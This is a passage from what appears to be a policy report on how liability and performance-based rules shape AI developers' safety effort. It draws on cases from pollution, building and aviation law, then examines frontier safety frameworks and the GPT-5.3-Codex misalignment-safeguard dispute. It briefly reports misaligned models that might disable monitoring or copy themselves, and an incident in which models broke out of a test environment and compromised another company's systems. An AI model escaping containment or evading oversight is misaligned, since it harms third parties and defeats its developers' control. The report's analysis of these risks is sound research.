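The earlier patents reduced costs but hardly improved removal. One year's inventions, about 71 patents, saved roughly $290,000 per scrubber, nearly a tenth of the average running cost of $3.05 million. The later patents improved both removal and costs. Popp also tested whether the earlier inventions could have removed more gas but sat unused until plants had a reason to install them. The test assumed that a patent had its greatest effect 17 years after its grant, which would place the benefits of 1970s inventions in the 1990s. The earlier patents still made almost no difference to removal.

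The scrubbers that plants bought follow the same pattern. Of 41 installed under the 90% rule, 18 removed exactly 90% and only seven removed more. Of 26 installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95%. Average removal was still higher under the 90% rule than before it. Of 33 scrubbers that predated the federal rules, 11 removed more than 90% but 20 removed less. The 90% rule seems to have brought weak performers up to the standard while giving strong ones no reason to exceed it.

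The number of patents did not rise after 1990, so counting patents alone would have missed the change in the inventions' purpose. A count of AI safety papers could mislead in the same way, because a cheaper way to run an old test and a more accurate test would each count as one.

Popp's comparison is limited because it covers only 26 scrubbers from the later period, and other things changed in the 1990s besides the law, such as a large fall in the price of low-sulphur coal. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%, although that bonus gave them no reason to go on to 95%. More importantly for AI, the study compares a required technology and threshold with a price on pollution, not a prescriptive rule with an open-ended duty. An AI developer under the EU Act can choose its methods, as plants could after 1990, but it gains little legally from reducing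 risk beyond an adequate level, as was true of plants before 1990. The permit system resembles full strict liability in the example of the three packages, because the firm paid for every ton that remained. Popp's results therefore support the prediction that a threshold directs invention towards lower costs, even when the firm can choose how to reach it.

Another part of American air-pollution law came closer to the EU's "state of the art". As Popp recounts, from 1977 builders of large new plants had to show that they would use the "best available control technology", which officials decided case by case. Early guidance let builders reject a stricter technology because of its cost, energy use or effect on local jobs. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency told them to start with the most stringent technology available. They could reject it only if it was technically or economically infeasible,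 and then had to consider the next most stringent.

In areas with poor air, a new plant had to match the most stringent technology in use in any state, unless the cost would prevent it from operating. The standard therefore depended on other firms' work, but unlike best practice in the EU code, it followed the best plant in the country, so a group of firms could not keep it low once a single plant had done better. Popp does not estimate the separate effects of these rules, so they are better evidence of how to write a demanding duty than of how well one works. The rules also relied on officials being able to rank technologies by how much pollution each removed.

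*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes rules and industry programmes that require managers to assess their risks and write plans for dealing with them, without prescribing a method or a result. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York are largely of this type. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied a close equivalent, state programmes that required manufacturers to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for preventing pollution. Toxic releases fell further at plants under these laws than at other plants, although the benefit appears to have faded after some years.

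A plan can reduce pollution even if the law demands no particular result. A manager who has to trace where a chemical goes may discover that the plant is throwing away material it paid for. The easiest savings come first, which could explain why the benefit faded. But states that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that reduce pollution, such as stronger public pressure, and the data on toxic releases come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases fall or rise, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. They may fall because a plant cleans up, or rise because it starts reporting pollution it had left out.

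*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes the American meat inspection system introduced in 1997, which combines company plans with testing. Each processor identifies the points where contamination could enter its plant and sets its own controls. Government laboratories then test samples for salmonella against an enforceable limit. Plants do their own testing for E. coli, and those limits are not enforceable because scientists had less evidence on which to base them. Many inspectors also lacked the training in microbiology to judge a company's plan. At one ConAgra beef plant, problems recurred from January 2001 until the summer of 2002 without inspectors taking action. The company then recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak. A single case can't establish the cause, but the system had no enforceable limit for E. coli.

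### Documents as a substitute for results

Employment discrimination is much harder to measure than pollution. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned it but gave employers little guidance on how to avoid it, and many responded with written policies and internal complaint procedures. A court considering a claim often cannot tell why a manager passed someone over for promotion, but it can easily check whether the company has a complaint procedure.

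*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory of legal endogeneity, in which organisations help to determine the meaning of the laws that govern them. In this theory, a vague law leads companies to create visible procedures. As the procedures spread, lawyers and managers come to regard them as the normal way to comply, and judges eventually accept their existence as evidence that a company treated people fairly. The researchers analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the employees suing had little clout and when the case depended on unobservable features of the organisation.

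For example, a company might let employees appeal to a personnel department that has rejected every appeal for ten years. A judge who asks only whether the appeal procedure exists, and not about its outcomes, would count it in the company's favour even though it protects nobody. Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* that employers did much better when judges relied on such structures uncritically.

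This last finding is a correlation. Employers with good procedures may also discriminate less, and a judge may mention a procedure briefly because the employee's case is weak for other reasons. Written opinions also leave out disputes that the parties settled. The growth in deference over 35 years is more informative for AI, because it suggests that a regulator may gradually accept a modest package more readily as it becomes common. Any extra caution that firms take under a vague standard, as in Calfee and Craswell's model, could then disappear as the industry settles on a familiar set of documents.

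Shavell observed that a court's standard of due care cannot include precautions the court can't see. The discrimination cases show that a court may substitute something it can see. A similar substitution contributed to the deaths of 14 people aboard a British military aircraft.

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel met a hot-air pipe in a compartment without a fire-suppression system. Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

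The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups, and the ministry's team later classified it as "tolerable".

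The document also contained clear factual errors, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists as a warning. It said the compartment had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. It said the hot pipe was used only when the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet had about one such leak a fortnight.

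Maintenance workers and aircrew could have corrected much of this at little cost. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the personnel who operated the Nimrods at their home base in Scotland had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The stronger method here was to look at the aircraft and ask the people who worked on it. The usual explanation for minimal compliance, that better evidence costs too much, therefore does not fit the Nimrod well.

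Two organisations were supposed to check the manufacturer's work, and both signed it off. According to the executive summary, the ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior employee and didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The inquiry also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this had little reason to examine the argument for it. The ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money, with a target of cutting its logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years.

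Each reviewer could also be reassured by the other's involvement. An independent adviser made the process look more rigorous, but two signatures added nothing if neither signatory had studied the evidence. Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in military safety cases more generally, including excessive length, obscure language and audits that checked process instead of substance. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector had similarly testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

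An inquiry into one disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, since nobody holds an inquiry when a good safety case prevents an accident. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, bringing the work in-house and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, says a safety-case system needs people with the skill to challenge the argument as well as people who can write it.

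Some AI developers have started to write safety cases, and developers already do most of this work in-house. This avoids the problem in the Nimrod case, where the operators did not know about the safety case, but the people who write the safety cases work for a company that wants to release the model. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could also repeat the weakness that the railway inspector described.

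### Failures that take years to appear

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules in 1991 with a code that stated the results a building should achieve. The earlier rules had imposed high costs and left builders little room to use cheaper alternatives. Under the new Building Act, a builder could use any design or material that met the code's objectives. Local authorities checked compliance, but developers could instead hire a private certifier, whose certificate the authority had to accept. May notes that the act set no requirements for inspecting buildings during construction.

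Builders used their freedom to adopt new kinds of exterior cladding, including synthetic stucco. From the mid-1990s, water began getting in behind it. The walls often had no cavity or drainage to let them dry, and a 1995 change in standards had allowed untreated pine frames, so the timber rotted. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, cites one of NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings and another of NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

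May traces the failure to weak checking. Neither local officials nor private certifiers could judge how the new claddings would perform, and the national authority gave them little guidance. Some local authorities also avoided strict enforcement to attract development. A developer could choose a lenient district, then choose between the local authority and a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards, especially for unconventional designs.

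As with the Nimrod, the missing precautions were often cheap. Builders told the official investigation behind the Hunn report that proper drainage and flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints, would not have added significantly to construction costs. They would also have saved money over a building's life by preventing rot, but the savings would have gone to a later owner rather than the builder who paid for the work. The Hunn report found that responsibility was spread across so many contractors and subcontractors that often nobody took charge of the whole building, and that building inspectors tended to get most of the blame in lawsuits.

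The law also limits claims to ten years after the act or omission that caused the damage. Mosley gives the example of a complex of 61 townhouses built in Auckland around 2000. Investigators found systematic defects there in 2024. By then the owners' time to sue had run out, and the price of a unit had fallen from a high of NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000. Mosley argues that the limit encourages the industry to use cladding that lasts ten years, although the building should stand for much longer. In the terms of the economic models, the share of the harm that a builder expects to pay for falls to zero if the harm appears after the limit.

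Some researchers dispute that the crisis discredits performance-based law. In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) question the common view that the legislation itself failed. *Regulating the Building Industry* argues that NZ$11.3 billion is the cost of repairs, not the net cost of the reform. The figure leaves out any savings from cheaper construction, so the net loss was probably smaller. It also isn't compared with what would have happened under the old rules.

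May finds that similar cladding problems occurred in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where building rules were more prescriptive than New Zealand's. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canadian codes had caught up, and American authorities revised their model codes after recognising the problem. May concludes that leaks would probably have occurred in New Zealand under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. This judgement draws on only a few places and lacks a controlled comparison, but it suggests that New Zealand's main mistake was to give builders more freedom without improving the system for noticing when they used it badly.

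### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

In most of these cases, firms provided what someone checked for. Plants bought scrubbers that removed exactly 90%, employers created complaint procedures that judges could see, and BAE Systems delivered a long document to reviewers who did not study it. This broadly fits the sceptics' prediction of minimal sufficient compliance. It also fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work.

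The American permit system and the New Zealand building code both let firms choose their methods, but with opposite results. Power plants could install a better scrubber or switch to cleaner coal, and the law charged them for whatever pollution was left. New Zealand's builders could choose almost any cladding, but for years nobody measured how much water it let in. Freedom of method encouraged better performance where a regulator could measure the result and make the firm pay for it, but without those conditions it encouraged firms to cut costs. Comparing two different industries can't isolate the cause, but the economic models predict the same pattern.

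The pollution plans are harder to reconcile with the Nimrod safety case, since both were duties to examine a hazard and write down how to manage it. The plants Bennear studied became cleaner, but the Nimrod team's work left the aircraft as dangerous as before. One likely reason is that the plants' managers could learn something useful and save money by acting on it, while the Nimrod team expected to document a conclusion it already held. The plants also reported their releases, so anyone could see if a plan promised cleaner production while releases kept rising. The Nimrod fleet had warning signs too, including frequent fuel leaks and the rupture of a hot-air duct on another aircraft in 2004, but nobody used them to test the claims in the safety case.

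The quality of the evidence also differs. Popp and Bennear compare many plants and can at least partly separate the effect of a law from other influences. The court study covers a large random sample, but it is better evidence of how judges reason than of how employers behave. The Nimrod and New Zealand cases describe in much more detail how a system broke down, so they are good evidence of how minimal compliance can get past reviewers. They are poor evidence of how often it does, since these cases became well known because the system failed.

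### Risks that no one can meter

A regulator can measure a chimney's emissions directly. The catastrophes that AI laws aim to prevent are supposed to be extremely rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence of how safe a model is. To be 95% confident that a model had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, a regulator relying only on the absence of accidents would need about 3,000 years of accident-free use, or the equivalent from many similar models. The Nimrod's 30 years of service were weak evidence for the same reason, but reviewers treated them as proof that the aircraft was safe.

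The permit system, the most successful example here, is also the hardest to copy, because a regulator cannot charge a developer for each unit of catastrophic risk if nobody can measure the units. The American procedure for choosing the best available technology also transfers poorly to AI. An EPA official could see that a scrubber that removed 95% of a pollutant was better than one that removed 90%, but an AI regulator comparing two tests for hidden abilities may not know which is more accurate.

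However, some parts of AI safety are measurable. Testers can count how often a set of attacks gets past a filter, or run a human uplift study. These measurements resemble the salmonella tests more than a chimney meter, because they check for a sign of danger instead of counting the final harm. They are also easier to game than a salmonella test, because a developer can train a filter to block nearly all the known attacks while a new one still succeeds. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its attacks secret and changing them often, but it would need staff who could invent good ones.

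Fire safety offers a model for dangers that engineers must predict. May describes an American code that lets engineers depart from prescriptive rules if they show that their design performs adequately in eight fire scenarios. A similar set for AI might include a novice seeking help with a weapon and a model trying to disable its monitoring. Critics of the method point out that fire deaths depend partly on how people behave, which is hard to predict. Prediction is even harder with AI because an attacker can study the safeguards and choose a scenario that the test left out.

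Fire officials have also struggled to say how much risk is acceptable. In one survey that May cites, only 20% of officials involved in writing codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable number of deaths. The EU code avoids that difficulty by having each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk. This may be a practical compromise, but the regulator then has to judge the criteria as well as the evidence that the developer met them.

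Popp assumed that a scrubber lasts about 30 years, and the 90% rule remained in force for more than a decade. AI research moves so fast that tests become obsolete much sooner, which makes the case for open-ended duties stronger than it was for power plants. But reviewers' knowledge also becomes outdated faster, and New Zealand's building inspectors could not keep up even with new kinds of cladding. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the country's building controls, argues that regulators of novel technology need new institutions to pool technical knowledge and make decisions when nobody can accurately measure how a product will perform in every use.

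Building and AI also differ in how quickly failures come to light. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also examines the New Zealand reforms, and its summary attributes part of the failure to weak feedback from local authorities and to the limited ability of insurance and lawsuits to identify the causes of leaks and put a price on them. AI developers can learn about some failures much faster, because users often find ways around a new safeguard within days of its release. A developer that hosts the model itself can also change the safeguard for everyone at once, whereas the owner of a leaky house has to replace the walls. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, and it does not help with dangers that stay hidden until the first serious accident. For those dangers, a regulator would depend most on the developer's own account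 of its tests.

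## What developers have written in their safety frameworks

Some frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them, and several have rewritten them more than once. The early versions show what companies would promise voluntarily, but companies wrote the later ones knowing that a regulator might hold them to what they wrote.

### Why a developer might promise less

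California's SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own promises, which makes precise promises risky. If a developer promises to run a human uplift study before every major release, an outsider can check whether it did. But a developer that promises only "evaluations appropriate to the risk" can hardly be in breach, because it decides what is appropriate.

Suppose a developer plans four major releases a year, each with a one-in-four chance that the uplift study won't be ready in time. If it has promised the study, about once a year it must delay a product, publicly change its framework or risk a fine. With the vaguer wording, it can release on time without explanation. It may still run the same studies, but it gains no legal benefit from promising them.

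The $1 million maximum fine is too small to explain much caution by itself. A delayed launch or a public accusation of breaking a safety promise would probably cost a large developer more. A company that sees a problem coming can amend its framework, so precise promises are riskiest when the company might break one without noticing.

Developers also have reasons to be specific. Customers and job applicants can't tell a vague promise from an empty one, and a regulator applying the EU code can find a vague framework inadequate. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky for a company to exaggerate how much testing it has done, although it can avoid that risk by claiming less. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and notes that the law does not require an independent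 audit.

If these incentives affect what developers write, their frameworks are likely to be precise about things developers fully control, such as review dates, and vague about things that depend on unfinished research or might delay a release.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation. They assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well and 100% if it was exemplary. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

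Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing text on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
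| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could therefore have tripled its score by copying promises its peers had already published. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow established practices from banking or aviation. For example, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits. For risk analysis, even the best available text scored poorly, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify.

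The frameworks were more precise about protecting models from theft, where the peer ceiling was 74%, than about preventing misuse by customers, where it was 40%. This fits the expectation that companies make firm promises about things they control. But the gap could also exist because computer security has had decades to develop standard practices, while safeguards against misuse are new.

Most of these frameworks predate the new laws, so their low scores are not evidence that the laws made companies cautious. The scores do show that, while frameworks were voluntary, better practices did not spread just because examples had been published. The criteria were deliberately aspirational, and they check whether a promise exists, not whether it is a good one, so a company can score well for setting a capability threshold that is far too high. Some of the best-scoring promises may also be empty.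 For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judge a single framework much more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object allows, encourages or compels people to do. They sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from allowing an action to demanding it, and compared its coverage with a list of 24 categories of AI risk. They found that it "requests" evaluation of some risks in three of the categories and "demands" evaluation of none.

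Part of this result follows from the method. One reason the paper gives for finding no demands is that the framework is only a PDF file, and by that standard hardly any company policy could demand anything. Many of the categories the framework doesn't cover, such as unequal performance across groups, also fall outside its stated purpose of preventing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

Their findings about discretion are more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the internal safety advisory group and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. But an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a promise by accepting a risk, because the framework gives its leaders the authority to accept it.

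### Wording before and after the laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it must have under the EU code. The stated purpose of the new framework is to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of various laws, while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

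This arrangement reduces the conflict between ambition and legal risk, since a company can describe demanding practices in a voluntary policy and promise less in its legal framework. But the state may be unable to enforce the more demanding promises. A court might still treat the voluntary policy as part of the legal framework, particularly if the framework refers to it, as OpenAI's does. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

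The table compares four developers' texts. For OpenAI, it shows the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) beside the 2026 legal framework, which did not replace it. The Google DeepMind and xAI entries come from the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. Both entries cover revisions made in 2025, around the time the EU's duties began to apply but before SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
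|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards for a model with "High" hacking ability | Set standards for preventing both misuse and misbehaviour by the model | "Appropriate" mitigations |
| OpenAI | Stopping at the highest capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Stopping | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No commitment to pause alone |
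| Anthropic | Outside review | Roughly yearly check that it followed procedure | An oversight trust can request outside review of risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases | "Will be updated" through new attacks and threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
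| xAI | Outside attacks on its safeguards | Commitment to have them tested | No such commitment |
| xAI | Alerting law enforcement | Immediately | "May notify" |

Most of these changes make a breach harder to prove. Anyone with the right data could check whether AI research had doubled its pace since 2020–2024, but "historical rates" has no fixed starting point. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know which body is responsible. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice. Neither company published reasons for the changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies found the old promises mistaken or just inconvenient.

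xAI's revision is the more suspicious because of its timing. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final version in August omitted them. A draft isn't a binding promise, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid being held to them would have done the same.

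OpenAI's legal framework broadens some commitments and loosens others. The Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the thresholds in SB 53. One of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. The new category still has no defined tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The law seems to have led OpenAI to list this risk before anyone had a good test for it.

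The thresholds hardly changed. OpenAI's second cyber tier has almost the same description as the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework, and the third matches its "Critical" level. But the legal framework does not attach particular safeguards to each tier. In it, OpenAI also promises "state-of-the-art evaluations", the EU code's own standard, without saying which tests would qualify. Its commitments on timing are exact. OpenAI will review the legal framework at least every 12 months, publish material changes within 30 days and consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The first two commitments closely follow SB 53. As one would expect from the incentives, OpenAI promises to meet the deadlines set by law but does not publicly specify a method where the law leaves it open. The AI Office may receive a more detailed version, since the EU code requires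 only a summary to be public.

Anthropic's revision is harder to classify. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* examines in detail. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. SB 53 does not explain the change well, because Anthropic had already moved its legal promises to another document. But the company's reasons suggest that laws enforcing only a developer's own plan have a weakness, since they give a company no assurance that its rivals will stop when it does.

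Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also introduced risk reports, rules for reviewing them externally and a roadmap of safety goals. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The regular outside reviews under the previous policy covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, while reviewers of the risk reports could also challenge the company's conclusions.

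That same month, Anthropic said it had met two of its roadmap goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects, and the other was to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It said it had replaced the first with more detailed goals. A company can be fairly sure of launching a project or finishing a report, but not of making its models safer. In that respect the roadmap resembles OpenAI's exact deadlines, though the more detailed goals may be more demanding.

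Frameworks have tended to cover more dangers while leaving companies more room to decide how to respond. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals and models that copy themselves without permission.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on where a condition appears in a table. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as having "High" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on whole computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had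 no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough for the "High" rating, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

The rating raised questions about two kinds of safeguards. OpenAI introduced several measures against misuse by customers, including monitoring conversations and checking some users' identities. The dispute was about the second kind, safeguards against misalignment when large numbers of OpenAI's own staff use the model. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and one that is good at hacking might be able to disable the systems meant to monitor or confine it.

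OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a table of capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For "High" hacking ability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The risk column, however, describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

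The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued SB 53 had made these commitments legally binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its report on the model, OpenAI had already called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only if a model had both "High" hacking ability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

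The text gives some support to both readings. The safeguards column, the natural place to look for a requirement, contains no exception for models without autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. In OpenAI's favour, the framework describes the safeguards as specific to the risks beside them, and the only risk in that row involving misalignment mentions autonomy.

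The difference between the readings is smaller than it first appears. Another table in the framework lists arguments a company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. So even under the stricter reading, OpenAI could have relied on a lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make that case in a formal safeguards report, with evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk. Under its own reading, it only had to conclude that the condition for needing the safeguards did not apply.

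The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of computer tasks. According to Nolan, OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. For hacking, being unable to rule out a dangerous level of ability was enough for a "High" rating, but OpenAI did not apply the same precaution to autonomy.

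This gives OpenAI little incentive to improve the test. As long as the substitutes suggest that a model lacks autonomy, OpenAI can avoid the misalignment safeguards. A more accurate test could confirm that result, or it could mean more work for the company before its staff could use the model widely. OpenAI nevertheless said it was working to measure autonomy better. Its safety researchers may want to know how autonomous its models are, and a model that escaped its controls could damage the company far more than a fine.

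The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked on 10 February. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, and noted that a developer can change its plan as needed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing the narrower wording before the release, so a company that reviews its promises in time can easily escape them.

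Developers may learn from this to write narrower promises. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, which would make the text more precise but less demanding than the critics' reading. The legal framework it published three months later has no separate requirement for misalignment safeguards at that level, so the question doesn't arise. OpenAI may have planned a shorter legal document anyway, and we can't infer its motives from one case. But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had written down a specific safeguard for a given level of ability.

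### When wording and conduct differ

A framework shows which promises a developer was willing to make at the risk of breaking them. It is much weaker evidence of what the developer does, which can be better or worse than the text suggests. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests, although Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. By contrast, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for five months before GPT-5.3-Codex appeared, although by its own reading its framework did not require this. OpenAI also admitted that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report, because it examined the model's actions only after they happened.

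In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards an accident, because each success makes the next risk look more acceptable. They base this on past disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which show how this drift can happen but not how often it does. They also cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems.

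Fortune (2026) reported that after that incident, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the misalignment safeguards at the centre of the February dispute. Less than a month later, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

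The 2025 version called for a halt to "further development" at the "Critical" level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Pausing some work partly meets that commitment, but whether it fully does depends on how much other development continued. The commitment may have influenced the decision, but the July incident alone gave OpenAI strong reasons to stop and improve its security. Any such influence came from the voluntary framework, because the legal framework OpenAI had published in May contained no instruction to halt.

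## Which new safety methods developers adopted, and why

Tests and safeguards require staff, computing power and time, so a developer's choice of methods is harder to fake than the wording of its framework. Since 2025, five recent safety methods have each been adopted by at least one frontier developer. Comparing when developers adopted each method with the dates of legal duties, accidents and rivals' decisions gives some idea of their motives. The most important legal dates are August 2025, when the EU duties began to apply; January 2026, when SB 53 took effect in California; and August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties.

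### Five methods from research to practice

A weapons classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens users' requests, the main model's answers or both, and blocks those that look dangerous. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, used a language model to generate example conversations from it, and trained the classifiers on those. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a single technique that unlocked most of the forbidden answers, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points compared with an unprotected model, but required 23.7% more computation.

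In April 2025, OpenAI used a monitor of this kind to screen requests to its o3 and o4-mini models about biological and chemical dangers. These models answered such questions better than their predecessors. Anthropic turned on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 a month later. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the ability level at which its own Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards. In August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card that described filters against biological and chemical weapons.

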